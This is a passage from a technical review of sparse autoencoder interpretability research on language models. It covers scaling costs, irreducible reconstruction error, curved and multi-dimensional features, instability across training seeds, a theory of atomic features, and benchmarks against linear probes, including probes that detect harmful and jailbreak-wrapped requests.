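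Memory would be a problem too. Each layer's SAE would have 20 trillion parameters. In full precision, the weights and Adam's running averages would take up 240 terabytes, enough to fill 3,000 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each.

The billion is the least certain number here. OpenAI wrote in *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), the post that accompanied Gao's paper, that a full map of a frontier model's concepts might need billions or trillions of latents, but it gave no calculation. If each latent needs a fixed number of examples, a trillion latents would need a thousand times as many tokens as a billion. The compute per layer would then rise a million-fold, to 1.2 × 10³² operations, which is far more than any combination of the known savings could offset.

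Larger models also need larger dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error. Gao and colleagues found this when they compared models of different sizes from the GPT-4 family, with 32 latents active on each token. The larger models' error also fell more slowly as the dictionary grew.

### Describing and checking them

Descriptions would be cheap by comparison. A small language model reading a page or two of examples could plausibly describe a latent for a tenth of a cent. At that price, a billion descriptions per layer would cost $1 million for one layer and $100 million for 100 layers.

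Checking that the descriptions are right is harder. Bricken and colleagues' test, which predicts each latent's activity from its description, would cost up to $250 million per passage for a billion latents at 2023 prices. Prices have fallen a lot since then, but a useful test needs many passages. People couldn't check the descriptions by hand either, because someone who read one a minute would need more than 8,000 years of full-time work to get through a single layer.

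In *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026) argue that the main bottleneck has already moved from learning features to finding the interesting ones. They had GPT-5 mini describe 36,864 latents from SmolLM2, a small open model, using the 16 passages on which each latent fired most strongly. They built a map that places similar descriptions near each other, so users can start with broad groups and zoom in. The map helps with browsing, but it depends on the descriptions, some of which are weak. One is more like a list of examples than a concept: file extensions, abbreviations and the words "eyes", "dry" and "nasal".

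### The floor in the scaling laws

A larger dictionary can't capture all of an activation if part of it isn't a sparse sum of directions. The first sign of such a part came from scaling laws, formulas that predict how error falls as a system grows.

Gao and colleagues trained TopK SAEs of many sizes on GPT-4 and fitted a formula to the share of variance that a fully trained SAE leaves unexplained. With n latents, k of them active on each token, it is

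$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50}\,k^{0.26}\,n^{-0.017 - 0.042\ln k} \;+\; e^{-1.32}\,k^{-0.085}$$

The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows. The second doesn't contain n at all, so no number of latents can reduce it. Gao and colleagues call it the irreducible loss. These are the predicted shares of unexplained variance:

| Latents | k = 32 | k = 128 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 36% | 28% |
| 16 million | 30% | 23% |
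| 1 billion | 25% | 20% |
| 1 trillion | 22% | 18% |
| No limit | 20% | 18% |

The group could not train its 16-million-latent SAE to convergence, so the formula's predictions from that row down are extrapolations. If the formula holds, going from a million latents to a trillion removes only about a third of the error. Increasing k, the number of active latents, helps a little, but the formula applies only while k is far below the number of dimensions, because reconstruction becomes trivial as k approaches that number.

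The floor surprised the group, since an unlimited dictionary could in principle reconstruct everything. They suspect that activations contain a mixture of components, some with much less structure than others. To examine the extreme case, they trained SAEs on random noise in 768 dimensions. Error scaled as dictionary size to the power −0.04, compared with about −0.26 for GPT-2 activations of the same dimension. Halving the error therefore takes about 33 million times as many latents for noise, compared with about 14 times as many for GPT-2 activations. A noise-like component of the activations would look like a floor in any feasible experiment, even though its error would still be falling very slowly.

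### The error that stays

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, looked at what the leftover error contains. They worked mainly with Gemma Scope SAEs. For each one, they fitted a matrix B that predicts the reconstruction error from the original activation, which splits the error in two:

$$x - \hat{x} = Bx + r$$

Bx is the linear error, and r is the nonlinear error. The linear error accounted for 15% to 72% of the total error's variance, depending on the SAE. That is a lot for a single matrix, and it suggests that SAEs fail on whole subspaces of the activation.

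As dictionaries grew at a fixed L0, the linear error shrank, but in the middle layers of both Gemma models, the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant as a share of the activation's variance. In other layers it fell somewhat, though there were fewer SAEs to compare. Larger and smaller SAEs also reconstructed mostly the same tokens poorly. If the trend continues, an SAE with a billion latents would leave about as much nonlinear error as one with a million.

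The nonlinear error could still consist of rare features that even the largest dictionary had missed, so the group ran two tests. First, if a vector is a sum of nearly perpendicular features, each with a typical strength, its squared length is roughly a linear function of which features are present, and a linear probe on the activation should predict it. Such probes predicted the squared length of the activation itself almost perfectly and that of the linear error well, but did noticeably worse for the nonlinear error. Second, the group trained new SAEs on each part of the error. The SAE for nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for linear error, and its latents scored about five percentage points lower on automated descriptions.

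These differences are modest, and we can't tell from them what the nonlinear error is made of. We do know that it affects the model, because when the group added either part of the error back to the reconstruction, the model's predictions improved about as much as expected from that part's size.

With the dictionary fixed, encoding each token with a slower search for the best latents cut total unexplained variance by only 3–5% and left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. SAEs on earlier components of the model helped slightly more, predicting 4–14% of the nonlinear error. Raising L0 also reduced the nonlinear error. The main scaling results used an L0 of about 60, well below the 200–250 that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend for one of the same layers, so some of this error may come from using too few active latents.

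### Features with more than one dimension

Some features may also need more than one direction to represent. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) defines a multi-dimensional feature as irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into two simpler features that are either statistically independent or never active together. A feature for location might be reducible, because latitude and longitude could be independent features. A set of dog breeds is reducible because a dog usually has only one breed, so features for different breeds are rarely active together. A position on a circle is irreducible, because its two coordinates aren't independent and most points need both.

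To find such features, the group sorted an SAE's latents into clusters with similar dictionary directions. They then reconstructed activations from one cluster at a time and looked at the shape of the result. In GPT-2, the days of the week appeared in order around a circle in one cluster, the months in another, and the years of the twentieth century in a third. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months.

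The models also use these circles. Given prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. On the equivalent task with months, Mistral answered 125 of 144 correctly and Llama answered 143. The group then moved the model's activation to another day's position on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all the prompts. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as copying in the entire activation from a prompt about the other day.

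Even if a complete dictionary had a perfect latent for each day of the week, its list of labels from "Monday" to "Sunday" would leave out the arrangement that the model uses to count forward. The dictionary directions still contain this arrangement, and Engels and colleagues recovered it from them.

It is unclear how common such features are. The group scored 1,000 clusters for irreducibility, and the three circles ranked 9th, 15th and 28th. The group couldn't interpret most of the other high-scoring clusters. These could be features that people don't recognise or two-dimensional slices of higher-dimensional features, or they may not be features.

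The number of latents needed also depends on whether the circle is continuous, because a ring of seven separate points needs only seven latents, whereas a continuous circle has infinitely many points. Engels and colleagues found some evidence of continuity in Mistral 7B, where "very early on Tuesday" moved the activation towards Monday and "very late on Tuesday" moved it towards Wednesday.

In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this more thoroughly, mainly on Llama-3.1-8B. They gave the model sentences with a day and one of 22 clock times. The time moved the activation around the circle in the expected direction, but by at most 6.3 degrees, whereas neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far. Nearly all of the variation between hours (99.8%) lay outside the plane of the circle.

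They also steered the model around the ring while it completed sentences like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activation towards the next day hardly changed the predicted hour, but an equally large step off the ring, in the direction that separates late from early, changed it by one or two hours. In tens of thousands of excerpts from web pages, the activations formed seven clusters, with few activations between them. Seven latents for the weekdays, plus some for the time of day, would therefore be enough. But days of the week are discrete, so the result may well be different for colours, positions or quantities.

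### Can curved features use up the dictionary?

A smooth curve or surface is called a manifold. An SAE can represent a manifold, such as a circle of radius 1, in two ways. It can reconstruct every point on the circle exactly with four latents pointing up, down, left and right, but most points need two of them. It can also use only one latent per point, with each latent covering a short arc. The average squared error is then 0.18 with 4 latents, 0.05 with 8 and 0.006 with 24, and it keeps falling as latents are added but never reaches zero.

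Covering a manifold this way is called tiling, and it could take latents away from rare features. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat the problem as one of dividing a budget. If feature i is present on a share p_i of tokens, and an SAE with n_i latents for it has loss L_i(n_i), training should choose the numbers that minimise

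$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i) \quad \text{with} \quad \sum_i n_i = N$$

For a feature that is either on or off, the first latent removes most of the loss and a second adds nothing. With N latents, the loss is then lowest when each of the N most common features has one, which is close to the frequency rule for Claude 3 Sonnet. For a feature manifold, the loss might instead fall slowly with the number of latents n, in proportion to n^−β, so each additional latent would still help a little.

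Suppose a manifold is active on one token in ten, β is 0.05, and the SAE already uses a million latents to represent it. Adding one more latent to the manifold lowers the average loss by about 2.5 × 10⁻⁹. A latent for a new feature that appears once in a billion tokens lowers the loss by at most 1 × 10⁻⁹. The SAE therefore reduces its loss more by adding another latent to the manifold than by representing the new feature.

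More generally, let feature frequencies fall with rank i as i to the power −(1 + α). If β is larger than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to N. If β is smaller, it grows only as

$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the exponent is 0.7, so ten times as many latents capture only five times as many features. In one simulation, only the most common feature was a manifold and the others were ordinary. With β far below α, an SAE with 100 million latents captured just 3 million features.

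Whether real SAEs behave like this depends on the shape of real manifolds. When Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on hollow spheres, where every point is the same distance from the centre, the SAEs used more than 10,000 latents on some spheres and the loss was still falling. But when that distance varied between 0.5 and 2, the loss levelled off at about two latents per dimension, as in the four-latent solution for the circle.

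The likely reason is that a latent fires when the activation reaches far enough in its direction. With a threshold of 0.9, it fires on points of strength 1 within 26 degrees of that direction, on points of strength 2 within 63 degrees, and never on points of strength 0.5. A latent therefore can't be confined to the same short arc at every strength. Real features do vary in strength, including the weekday circle in GPT-2, which looks more like a cone as a result. Michaud and colleagues consider this probably the strongest argument against the pathological case.

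Their other evidence is less clear. Heavy tiling should produce many latents with nearly identical directions, but they found few in Gemma Scope SAEs. Some dictionaries had 10 to 100 latents with a cosine similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour, but in the one they examined closely, all of those neighbours were dead. They also tried to estimate α from how often latents fire. Frequency fell as a power of rank, with an exponent between −0.57 and −0.74, which they took to mean an α of 0.5 to 0.7. By their formula the exponent is −(1 + α), so α would be negative, which points to the harmless case. Neither reading is strong evidence, because splitting and absorption also change how often latents fire.

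*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) later did find tiling in a real model, reporting that SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B represent a manifold with many latents that each respond to a small region of it. Reconstruction of the manifold improves as more of these latents are included, and levels off only when their number is well above the number of dimensions the manifold occupies. That is more latents than the economical solution needs, but because reconstruction does level off, this isn't the runaway case either. Each latent gives only a narrow view of the concept, so a reader would have to interpret the group as a whole.

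Curvature may also help explain the floor in the scaling laws. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) fits a separate scaling law to each of the 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using 844 Gemma Scope SAEs. The error falls faster with dictionary size in some layers than in others, and the number of dimensions and the curvature of a layer's activations predict this rate better than the layer's depth does. In the six layers with enough dictionary sizes to estimate a floor, the floors follow the same order. This is only a correlation in a small sample, but we would expect it if sparse sums of straight directions leave some error when they approximate curved surfaces. Because of these differences, some layers would need far larger dictionaries than others to reach the same error, so we can't estimate the size of a complete map by multiplying one layer's dictionary size by the number of layers.

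## Does a model have one true set of features?

A dictionary can be complete only if there is a fixed list of features for it to contain. Suppose one dictionary has latents for three colours and three shapes, and another has nine latents for combinations such as "blue square". Both can describe a picture of a blue square. Whether the second dictionary is missing "blue" depends on whether the model represents "blue" as a separate feature.

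*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) defines a canonical set of features as one that is unique, complete and atomic (none of its features breaks down into smaller ones). Bricken and colleagues had conjectured that a large enough SAE would find such a set. If so, two SAEs trained on the same model should learn the same latents, larger dictionaries should eventually stop adding new latents, and no latent should break down into smaller ones.

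### Changing only the random seed

An SAE starts from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on an MLP in Pythia-160M. They trained both on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and changed only the seed.

Latents come in no particular order, so the two researchers first had to match them up. They ran the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine similarity, once on the detectors and once on the dictionary directions. They counted a latent as shared if both runs gave it the same partner, each with a similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of latents were shared. For SAEs with 131,072 latents on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

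Training more SAEs matched more of the latents, but slowly. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in any one still had no counterpart in the other eight. Some of these latents had clear meanings. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 on detection. The latent paired with it in the other run fired on fragments of words, and their similarity was only 0.10. A single run therefore probably misses concepts that another run would find. The overlap fell when the dictionary was larger or more latents were active, and rose with longer training. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activations but shouldn't count as a list of the features a model really uses.

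Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, studied which latents fail to reappear across training runs. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, 64 of them active at a time. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a dictionary direction whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. About 52% of latents were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%.

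Deleting stable latents harmed reconstruction and prediction much more than deleting unstable ones, even though the group deleted four times as many unstable latents. It deleted more of them because they fired less often (on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44%). Unstable latents also tended to respond to spelling. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their descriptions, compared with 11% for stable latents.

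Although the unstable directions differed between runs, they filled nearly the same part of activation space. To see how this could happen, the group built artificial data with 100 features in 32 dimensions and placed 20 of the features in a single plane. SAEs with different seeds reliably found the other 80, but the latents for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. With so many directions in one plane, many different sets of latents describe the data about equally well. A latent that fails to reappear may therefore represent information that the other dictionary also contains but divides differently among its latents. The experiment doesn't prove that every unstable latent in GPT-2 has this cause.

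The group also ran a control on GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable latents fell sharply, although many descriptions of latents still scored well. Stability therefore reflects something the model has learned, which description scores often fail to do.

More training data makes latents more stable only up to a point. In the GPT-2 experiment, the unstable share levelled off at about 8% by 10 billion tokens. SAEs also learn to reconstruct activations well long before their latents stabilize. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, SAEs for Gemma-2-2B trained on 5 million tokens preserved the model's predictions almost as well as one trained on 500 million. But only 2% of their latents closely matched those of the 500-million-token SAE, compared with 29% for SAEs trained on 50 million tokens.

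The number of active latents can matter even more. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that after a billion tokens, about 64% of latents were stable with 64 active, 56% with 128, and almost none with 256. This seems to conflict with Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's advice to use an L0 of 200–250 on one layer of Gemma-2-2B. The right L0 may differ between setups, or the most reproducible dictionary may not be the most accurate.

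In the same paper, six statistics from a single run predicted which latents would be stable, ranking a stable latent above an unstable one 87% of the time. Someone with only one dictionary can therefore flag the latents least likely to reappear in another run.

### Missing latents and latents with parts

SAEs of different sizes also learn partly different features. *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, a post by Bussmann and Leask, compared SAEs with 768 and 1,536 latents on the same layer of GPT-2 Small. In the larger SAE, 879 latents had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with some latent in the smaller one, and the other 657 did not. One of the 657 fired on "make sure". The most similar latent in the smaller SAE, with a cosine similarity of 0.35, fired on words such as "suggest" and "note".

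They then inserted latents from the larger SAE into the smaller one, one at a time:

| Latents from the larger SAE | Lowered the error | Raised the error |
|---|---|---|
| No close match in the smaller SAE | 628 | 29 |
| Close match in the smaller SAE | 281 | 598 |

Most of the latents with a close match raised the error when added, because the smaller SAE already represented their information, which was then counted twice. Adding all 657 latents without a close match cut the error by almost 10%, so the smaller SAE had been missing some information. Leask and colleagues repeated the comparison with SAEs of up to 12,288 latents and found new information at each increase in size. These results show that small SAEs are incomplete, but they can't show that SAEs of every size must be, because the sizes compared were tiny by current standards.

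To test whether latents have parts, the group trained a "meta-SAE" on the 49,152 dictionary directions of another GPT-2 SAE. It had 2,304 meta-latents and used about four of them to represent each direction. It broke a latent for Albert Einstein into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words that start with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-latents were similar to the latents of ordinary SAEs of about the same size.

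Many latents in large dictionaries therefore share components, as we would expect if sparsity rewards merging concepts. But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the latents' directions, so the components only partly account for them. A component also isn't necessarily more basic than the latent it belongs to. Producing Einstein's birth date requires something more specific than "German" plus "scientist", so "Einstein" may be the better unit for that purpose. Leask's group is unsure whether canonical units exist and recommends choosing a dictionary size to suit the task.

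### Can training make dictionaries agree?

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers have given up on consistency too early. They want every SAE paper to report how well independent runs agree, and propose this score for two dictionaries of m latents:

$$\frac{1}{m}\,\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big|\cos(a_i, a'_{\pi(i)})\big|$$

Here a_i and a′_i are the directions in the two dictionaries, and π ranges over all one-to-one pairings. TopK SAEs on the residual stream of Pythia-160M scored about 0.80. This is compatible with the 42% that Paulo and Belrose found on the same model, because an average similarity is more lenient than a threshold that both the detector and the direction must pass. Song and colleagues also used a dictionary half the size and chose the training settings that gave the highest consistency. Average similarity depended on how often a latent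 fired. It was 0.51 for latents that fired less than about 2.4 times per million tokens and 0.96 for the most common ones.

The group supports its case with a theorem from earlier work on sparse coding. Suppose two dictionaries both reconstruct a suitable set of examples exactly, with k latents active on each, and different sparse codes always give different activations. The dictionaries must then be identical, apart from the order and scale of their latents. But the suitable set contains

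$$k\binom{m}{k}^2$$

examples. For 16,384 latents with 64 active, that is more than 10³⁶⁰. Real SAEs also never reconstruct exactly. The theorem shows that sparse codes can have a unique solution, but it doesn't explain why two real SAEs agree or disagree.

Two training runs can learn different latents even when both closely match the true features. In one simulation, SAEs had 160 latents for 80 true features. The latents had an average similarity of 0.95 to the true features but only 0.77 to the other run's latents, because several latents could fit the same feature equally well.

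Runs can also agree for the wrong reasons. An L0 that is too low pushes training towards latents that mix features, and every run could learn the same mixtures. Runs can also agree because they started from the same initial directions. Brzozowski and Chung give this explanation for the stability of Archetypal SAEs, an earlier design that ties the dictionary to points in the data. Consistency is therefore a useful check, but it can't replace evidence that the model uses a latent.

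Several methods do improve it. Aligned training makes runs more alike, and *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) tries a penalty on the SAE's weights. The choice of design matters too, as these results from Gerasimov and colleagues on GPT-2 show:

| Design | L0 | Explained variance | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.83 | 81% | 0.3% |
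| TopK | 32 | 0.86 | 62% | 5% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.89 | 52% | 10% |
| TopK trained for several values of k | 64 | 0.88 | 72% | 3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.88 | 62% | 3% |

The older ReLU design was the most stable but reconstructed activations least accurately. Song's group instead found TopK more stable than ReLU, partly because many of their ReLU latents almost never fired.

Gerasimov's group avoided this trade-off by combining runs. They pooled the latents of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 most likely to reappear and trained the result briefly. The resulting model explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE. The method requires several training runs instead of one, and it selects against latents that only one run finds.

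### The atomic theory

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, make the strongest case so far for a fixed list. They start from a strict version of the linear representation hypothesis, which they call a postulate:

$$f(x) = A\,z(x)$$

Here f(x) is the model's vector for an input x. The matrix A has M columns of length one, which are the directions of the model's basic features, or atoms. The vector z(x) gives the strength of each atom. No strength is negative, and at most K of them are above zero. The postulate also requires some fixed γ > 0 such that

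$$\|Av\|_2 \ge \gamma\,\|v\|_2$$

for every vector v with at most 2K non-zero entries. The difference between two codes with K active atoms has at most 2K non-zero entries, so this condition prevents two different codes from producing the same activation.

The first theorem concerns any rival dictionary that meets the same kind of condition and reproduces every f(x) exactly, using m latents with at most k active. It assumes that every set of K atoms occurs together on some input, with strengths that vary freely. Then:

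- k can't be smaller than K.
- If m = M and k = K, the rival is the same dictionary in a different order.
- If m is smaller than M, the rival needs at least 2K active latents on some input.

The nine latents for coloured shapes are not a counterexample if the strengths of "blue" and "square" vary independently, even though they need only one active latent where the six separate ones need two. One fixed direction can't reproduce every mixture of the two strengths. The theorem doesn't prove that atoms exist. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that its conclusion is strong enough to be a reason to doubt the postulate.

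### The recovery principle

Real dictionaries are probably smaller than M, so the group's second theorem covers SAEs that are too small. Number the atoms from most to least common, and let p_i be the share of inputs on which atom i is active. The combined frequency of all atoms after the first m is

$$T(m) = \sum_{j=m+1}^{M} p_j$$

Suppose an SAE has m latents, allows K of them to be active, and reaches a loss within a constant factor of the best possible. Suppose also that every atom sometimes occurs without each of the others. The SAE then recovers every atom with

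$$p_i \ge C\,T(m)$$

where C doesn't depend on m or M. As the dictionary grows, T(m) shrinks, so the SAE recovers more and more of the list, starting with the most common atoms. Peng's group calls this the recovery principle. It would explain how SAEs can differ so much even if atoms exist, because nothing is guaranteed for rarer atoms.

The guarantee is weak, however. If frequencies fall with rank as i^−α, with α above 1, then T(m) is proportional to m^(1−α), and the number of atoms guaranteed is proportional to

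$$m^{\,1 - 1/\alpha}$$

For a dictionary with 131,072 latents, and ignoring the constant, this gives:

| α | Atoms guaranteed | Share of the dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 7 | 0.005% |
| 1.5 | 51 | 0.04% |
| 2 | 362 | 0.3% |
| 3 | 2,580 | 2% |

At α = 2, doubling the number of guaranteed atoms takes four times as many latents. Under Zipf's law, where α is 1, the formula gives no guarantee.

The group simulated data from 4,096 atoms in 512 dimensions, with eight active at a time. SAEs trained on this data recovered a far larger share of the atoms than the theorem guarantees. In one setting, about 94–96% of the latents in each smaller dictionary had a counterpart with similar activity in every larger one. The bound is therefore probably loose. The simulations can't show that language models have atoms, though, because the artificial data was generated from atoms.

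### Tests on two embedding models

Peng's group tested three predictions on two embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b. Embedding models turn a whole passage into one vector so that a search system can compare passages. The group trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on 90 million texts.

The first prediction was that many latents in a small dictionary would persist in all larger ones. At a cosine similarity threshold of 0.7, 73% of the directions in Gemini's 4,096-latent dictionary had a match in every larger dictionary, as did 69% of those in Nemotron's. When the group compared latents by when they fired, the figures were 60% and 66%.

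The second was that SAEs trained on different texts should share their common latents. Pairs of dictionaries trained on different datasets shared 26–59% of their directions. Principal components shared at most 15%, with a median of 1%, so the overlap between dictionaries isn't just a result of similar data.

The third prediction was the most surprising. A general latent that disappears as a dictionary grows should return once the dictionary is large enough for both the general concept and its special cases. The group tested this on spelling, geography and biological species, and recovery at every level of each hierarchy was best with 65,536 or 131,072 latents. The Gemini latent for text starting with "a" did vanish and return. This is how often the best latent for "a" fired on text with each of four beginnings:

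| Latents | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

With 2,048 latents, separate latents had taken over "ab", "ap" and "as". Each latent's direction combined the general "a" direction with something specific. Peng's group calls such combinations molecules and expects them to split into atoms in larger dictionaries. For example, one latent in the 4,096-latent dictionary mixed mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films, while the largest dictionary had a separate latent for each.

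But the largest SAEs also had 128 active latents, compared with 32 for the smallest. When the group gave the small SAEs 128 too, the dip disappeared. The general latent had vanished mainly because too few latents could be active, which fits the earlier evidence that a low L0 encourages absorption.

These results are hard to reconcile with the view that larger dictionaries only cut concepts into finer pieces. But they don't show that the pieces in the largest dictionary are atoms, because an even larger dictionary might break some of them up again. The group uses these latents only as stand-ins for atoms when it analyses molecules. Around 30% of the directions in the 4,096-latent dictionaries also did not persist.

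The group also suggests that different models might share one list of atoms, but the evidence for this is weaker. When the group matched the largest Gemini and Nemotron dictionaries by activity, only about 11,000 latents, or 8% of each dictionary, correlated at 0.7 or more.

### Would this hold for a generative model?

The theorems apply to any model whose activations satisfy the postulate, including a frontier model that generates text. The test results are harder to generalize, and Peng's group names residual streams as the next thing to test.

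The theorem's condition that atoms can combine freely is less plausible for residual-stream activations than for embeddings of whole passages. A passage can be about jazz, potatoes and tax law at once, so its embedding could combine almost any set of atoms. A residual-stream activation belongs to a single token, and no token is both "Sam" and "short". Hierarchies also break the condition, since "short" never occurs without "starts with S". For simple hierarchies, the group proves a weaker result, in which the SAE recovers when each atom is active but not necessarily its exact direction.

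The postulate also requires activations to be exact sums of a few directions, but SAEs on generative models leave errors that barely shrink as dictionaries grow. Curved features are another possible exception. Peng's group replies that atoms can produce curved shapes just by tending to be active together, and shows small sets of latents that reproduce the arrangement of dates and colours.

Most of what we know about generative models comes from the studies of random seeds, which used small generative models. Common latents reappeared much more reliably than rare ones, as the recovery principle predicts. The falling overlap in larger dictionaries is also compatible with the principle, because the number of shared latents can rise while their share falls. In the experiments by Paulo and Belrose, 42% of latents were shared in a dictionary of 32,768 (about 14,000) and 30% in a dictionary of 131,072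 (about 39,000), though these figures come from different models.

Trained models therefore probably have a core of common features that most good SAEs will find. There is much less evidence for a full list that includes rare features. If some features crowd into one plane, as in Gerasimov's simulation, it may be impossible to tell from the activations which directions in the plane are the real features. A complete map might then have to describe the plane as a whole instead of listing its features one by one.

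Anthropic could test the theory on a production model. Peng's group thinks the SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet had too few active latents (too low an L0), which would explain why one latent for San Francisco became eleven in the largest dictionary. If so, an SAE with a higher L0 and enough latents should again have a single latent that covers the whole city.

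## Are learned features more useful than simpler methods?

An SAE can be useful even if its latents aren't a model's true features. To find out, researchers have to compare SAEs with simpler methods on tasks people care about, as several groups have done since 2025. SAEs have mostly lost these comparisons when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change. They have done better in searches for concepts nobody had named in advance.

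### Detecting harmful requests

The simplest way to detect a known concept is to train a linear classifier, called a linear probe, on the model's activations. An SAE probe is the same kind of classifier, but it uses only a few SAE latents as inputs. Many researchers expected this restriction to improve performance on unfamiliar data, because a classifier with fewer inputs has fewer chances to learn accidental patterns in its training data.

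In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this on harmful requests, using layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They made the 4,046 training prompts deliberately tricky. Some wrapped a harmful request in a jailbreak, which is text meant to get past a model's safety training. Others quoted a harmful request but only asked for something innocent, such as a count of the words in the request. The 3,850 unfamiliar test prompts came from other datasets and used different jailbreaks and innocent tasks.

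The group measured success by AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a random harmful prompt a higher score than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. The linear probe scored 1.0 on held-out prompts like those in training and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. A probe on a single latent couldn't fit the training data. With about 20 latents, the SAE probe did nearly perfectly on familiar prompts but clearly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar ones. The group had predicted the opposite. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

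Part of the gap arose because the SAE's reconstructions lost information. A linear probe trained on the reconstructions scored 0.002 lower on familiar prompts and 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones than a probe trained on the original activations. No choice of latents could have recovered that information. The rest of the gap is harder to explain. The dictionary may lack the right latents, or "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few of the model's concepts.

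Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, argued that even a perfect SAE might have performed worse than the linear probe. In his view, the experiment tests whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, which isn't really a claim about SAEs. Neel Nanda, one of the DeepMind researchers, replied that people need to detect harmful intent, so a large gap in performance is evidence against SAEs whatever its cause. Nanda's point is the relevant one for someone choosing a monitor, because the linear probe is more accurate and takes less compute.

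The SAE did help with cleaning the data. Early on, one of the latents that best separated the two classes seemed to respond to question marks, and the group then noticed that only the harmless prompts contained questions. They removed this and other formatting differences before the final comparison, so the SAE probably contributed to the linear probe's success.

### More than a hundred datasets

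One task could be unusually bad for SAEs, so Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. For each task, they trained a classifier on the 16 or 128 latents whose average activity differed most between the two classes. The main results are for Gemma-2-9B.

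The group compared toolkits instead of single methods. For each task, they trained five kinds of classifier on the raw activations, picked the best using validation data, and recorded its score on separate test data. They then added SAE probes to the toolkit and repeated the process. If SAE probes were better on some tasks, and validation data identified those tasks, the average test score should have risen. With plenty of training data, they selected an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly.

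To test whether SAEs help when data is poor, researchers trained probes on as few as two examples, on sets in which one class made up only 5%, and on sets with up to half of the labels flipped at random. In the label-flipping test, they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression. SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement in any of these conditions.

On eight tasks with unfamiliar test data, SAE probes often generalised worse than logistic regression. For example, one latent identified English sentences containing "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99, but this fell to 0.64 on French translations of the sentences. The latent didn't fire on the French phrase.

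The choice of baseline also affected how well SAEs seemed to perform. When every probe read only the last token, SAEs won on 2.2% of datasets. An earlier Anthropic study had found a small advantage for SAEs by taking each latent's highest value across the whole prompt. When Kantamneni's group did the same on 60 datasets, SAEs won on 19.6% of them, but the raw-activation probes were still reading only one token. When the group let those probes read the whole prompt too, the SAEs' share fell to 8.7%. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the group says that promising results for SAEs kept disappearing when they looked hard for a strong alternative.

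Logistic regression also found the dataset faults that SAE latents had revealed. In a standard collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, one latent seemed to fire on ungrammatical text, including many sentences labelled as grammatical. The group had three language models judge 1,000 of the sentences, and their majority verdict disagreed with 25% of the labels. Logistic regression also pointed to mislabelled sentences, but the latent was more accurate on them. In another dataset, a punctuation latent revealed that AI-written texts were more likely than human ones to end in a full stop. Logistic regression led to the same discovery once the group ran it on ordinary text and looked at where it responded most strongly. The SAE's remaining advantage was convenience, because public SAEs come with descriptions of their latents.

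### Steering a model

Steering means changing a model's activations as it writes so that its output includes some concept. One of the simplest ways to do this is called difference in means. A researcher collects activations h⁺ from texts that contain the concept and h⁻ from texts that don't, and computes

$$w = \text{mean}(h^+) - \text{mean}(h^-)$$

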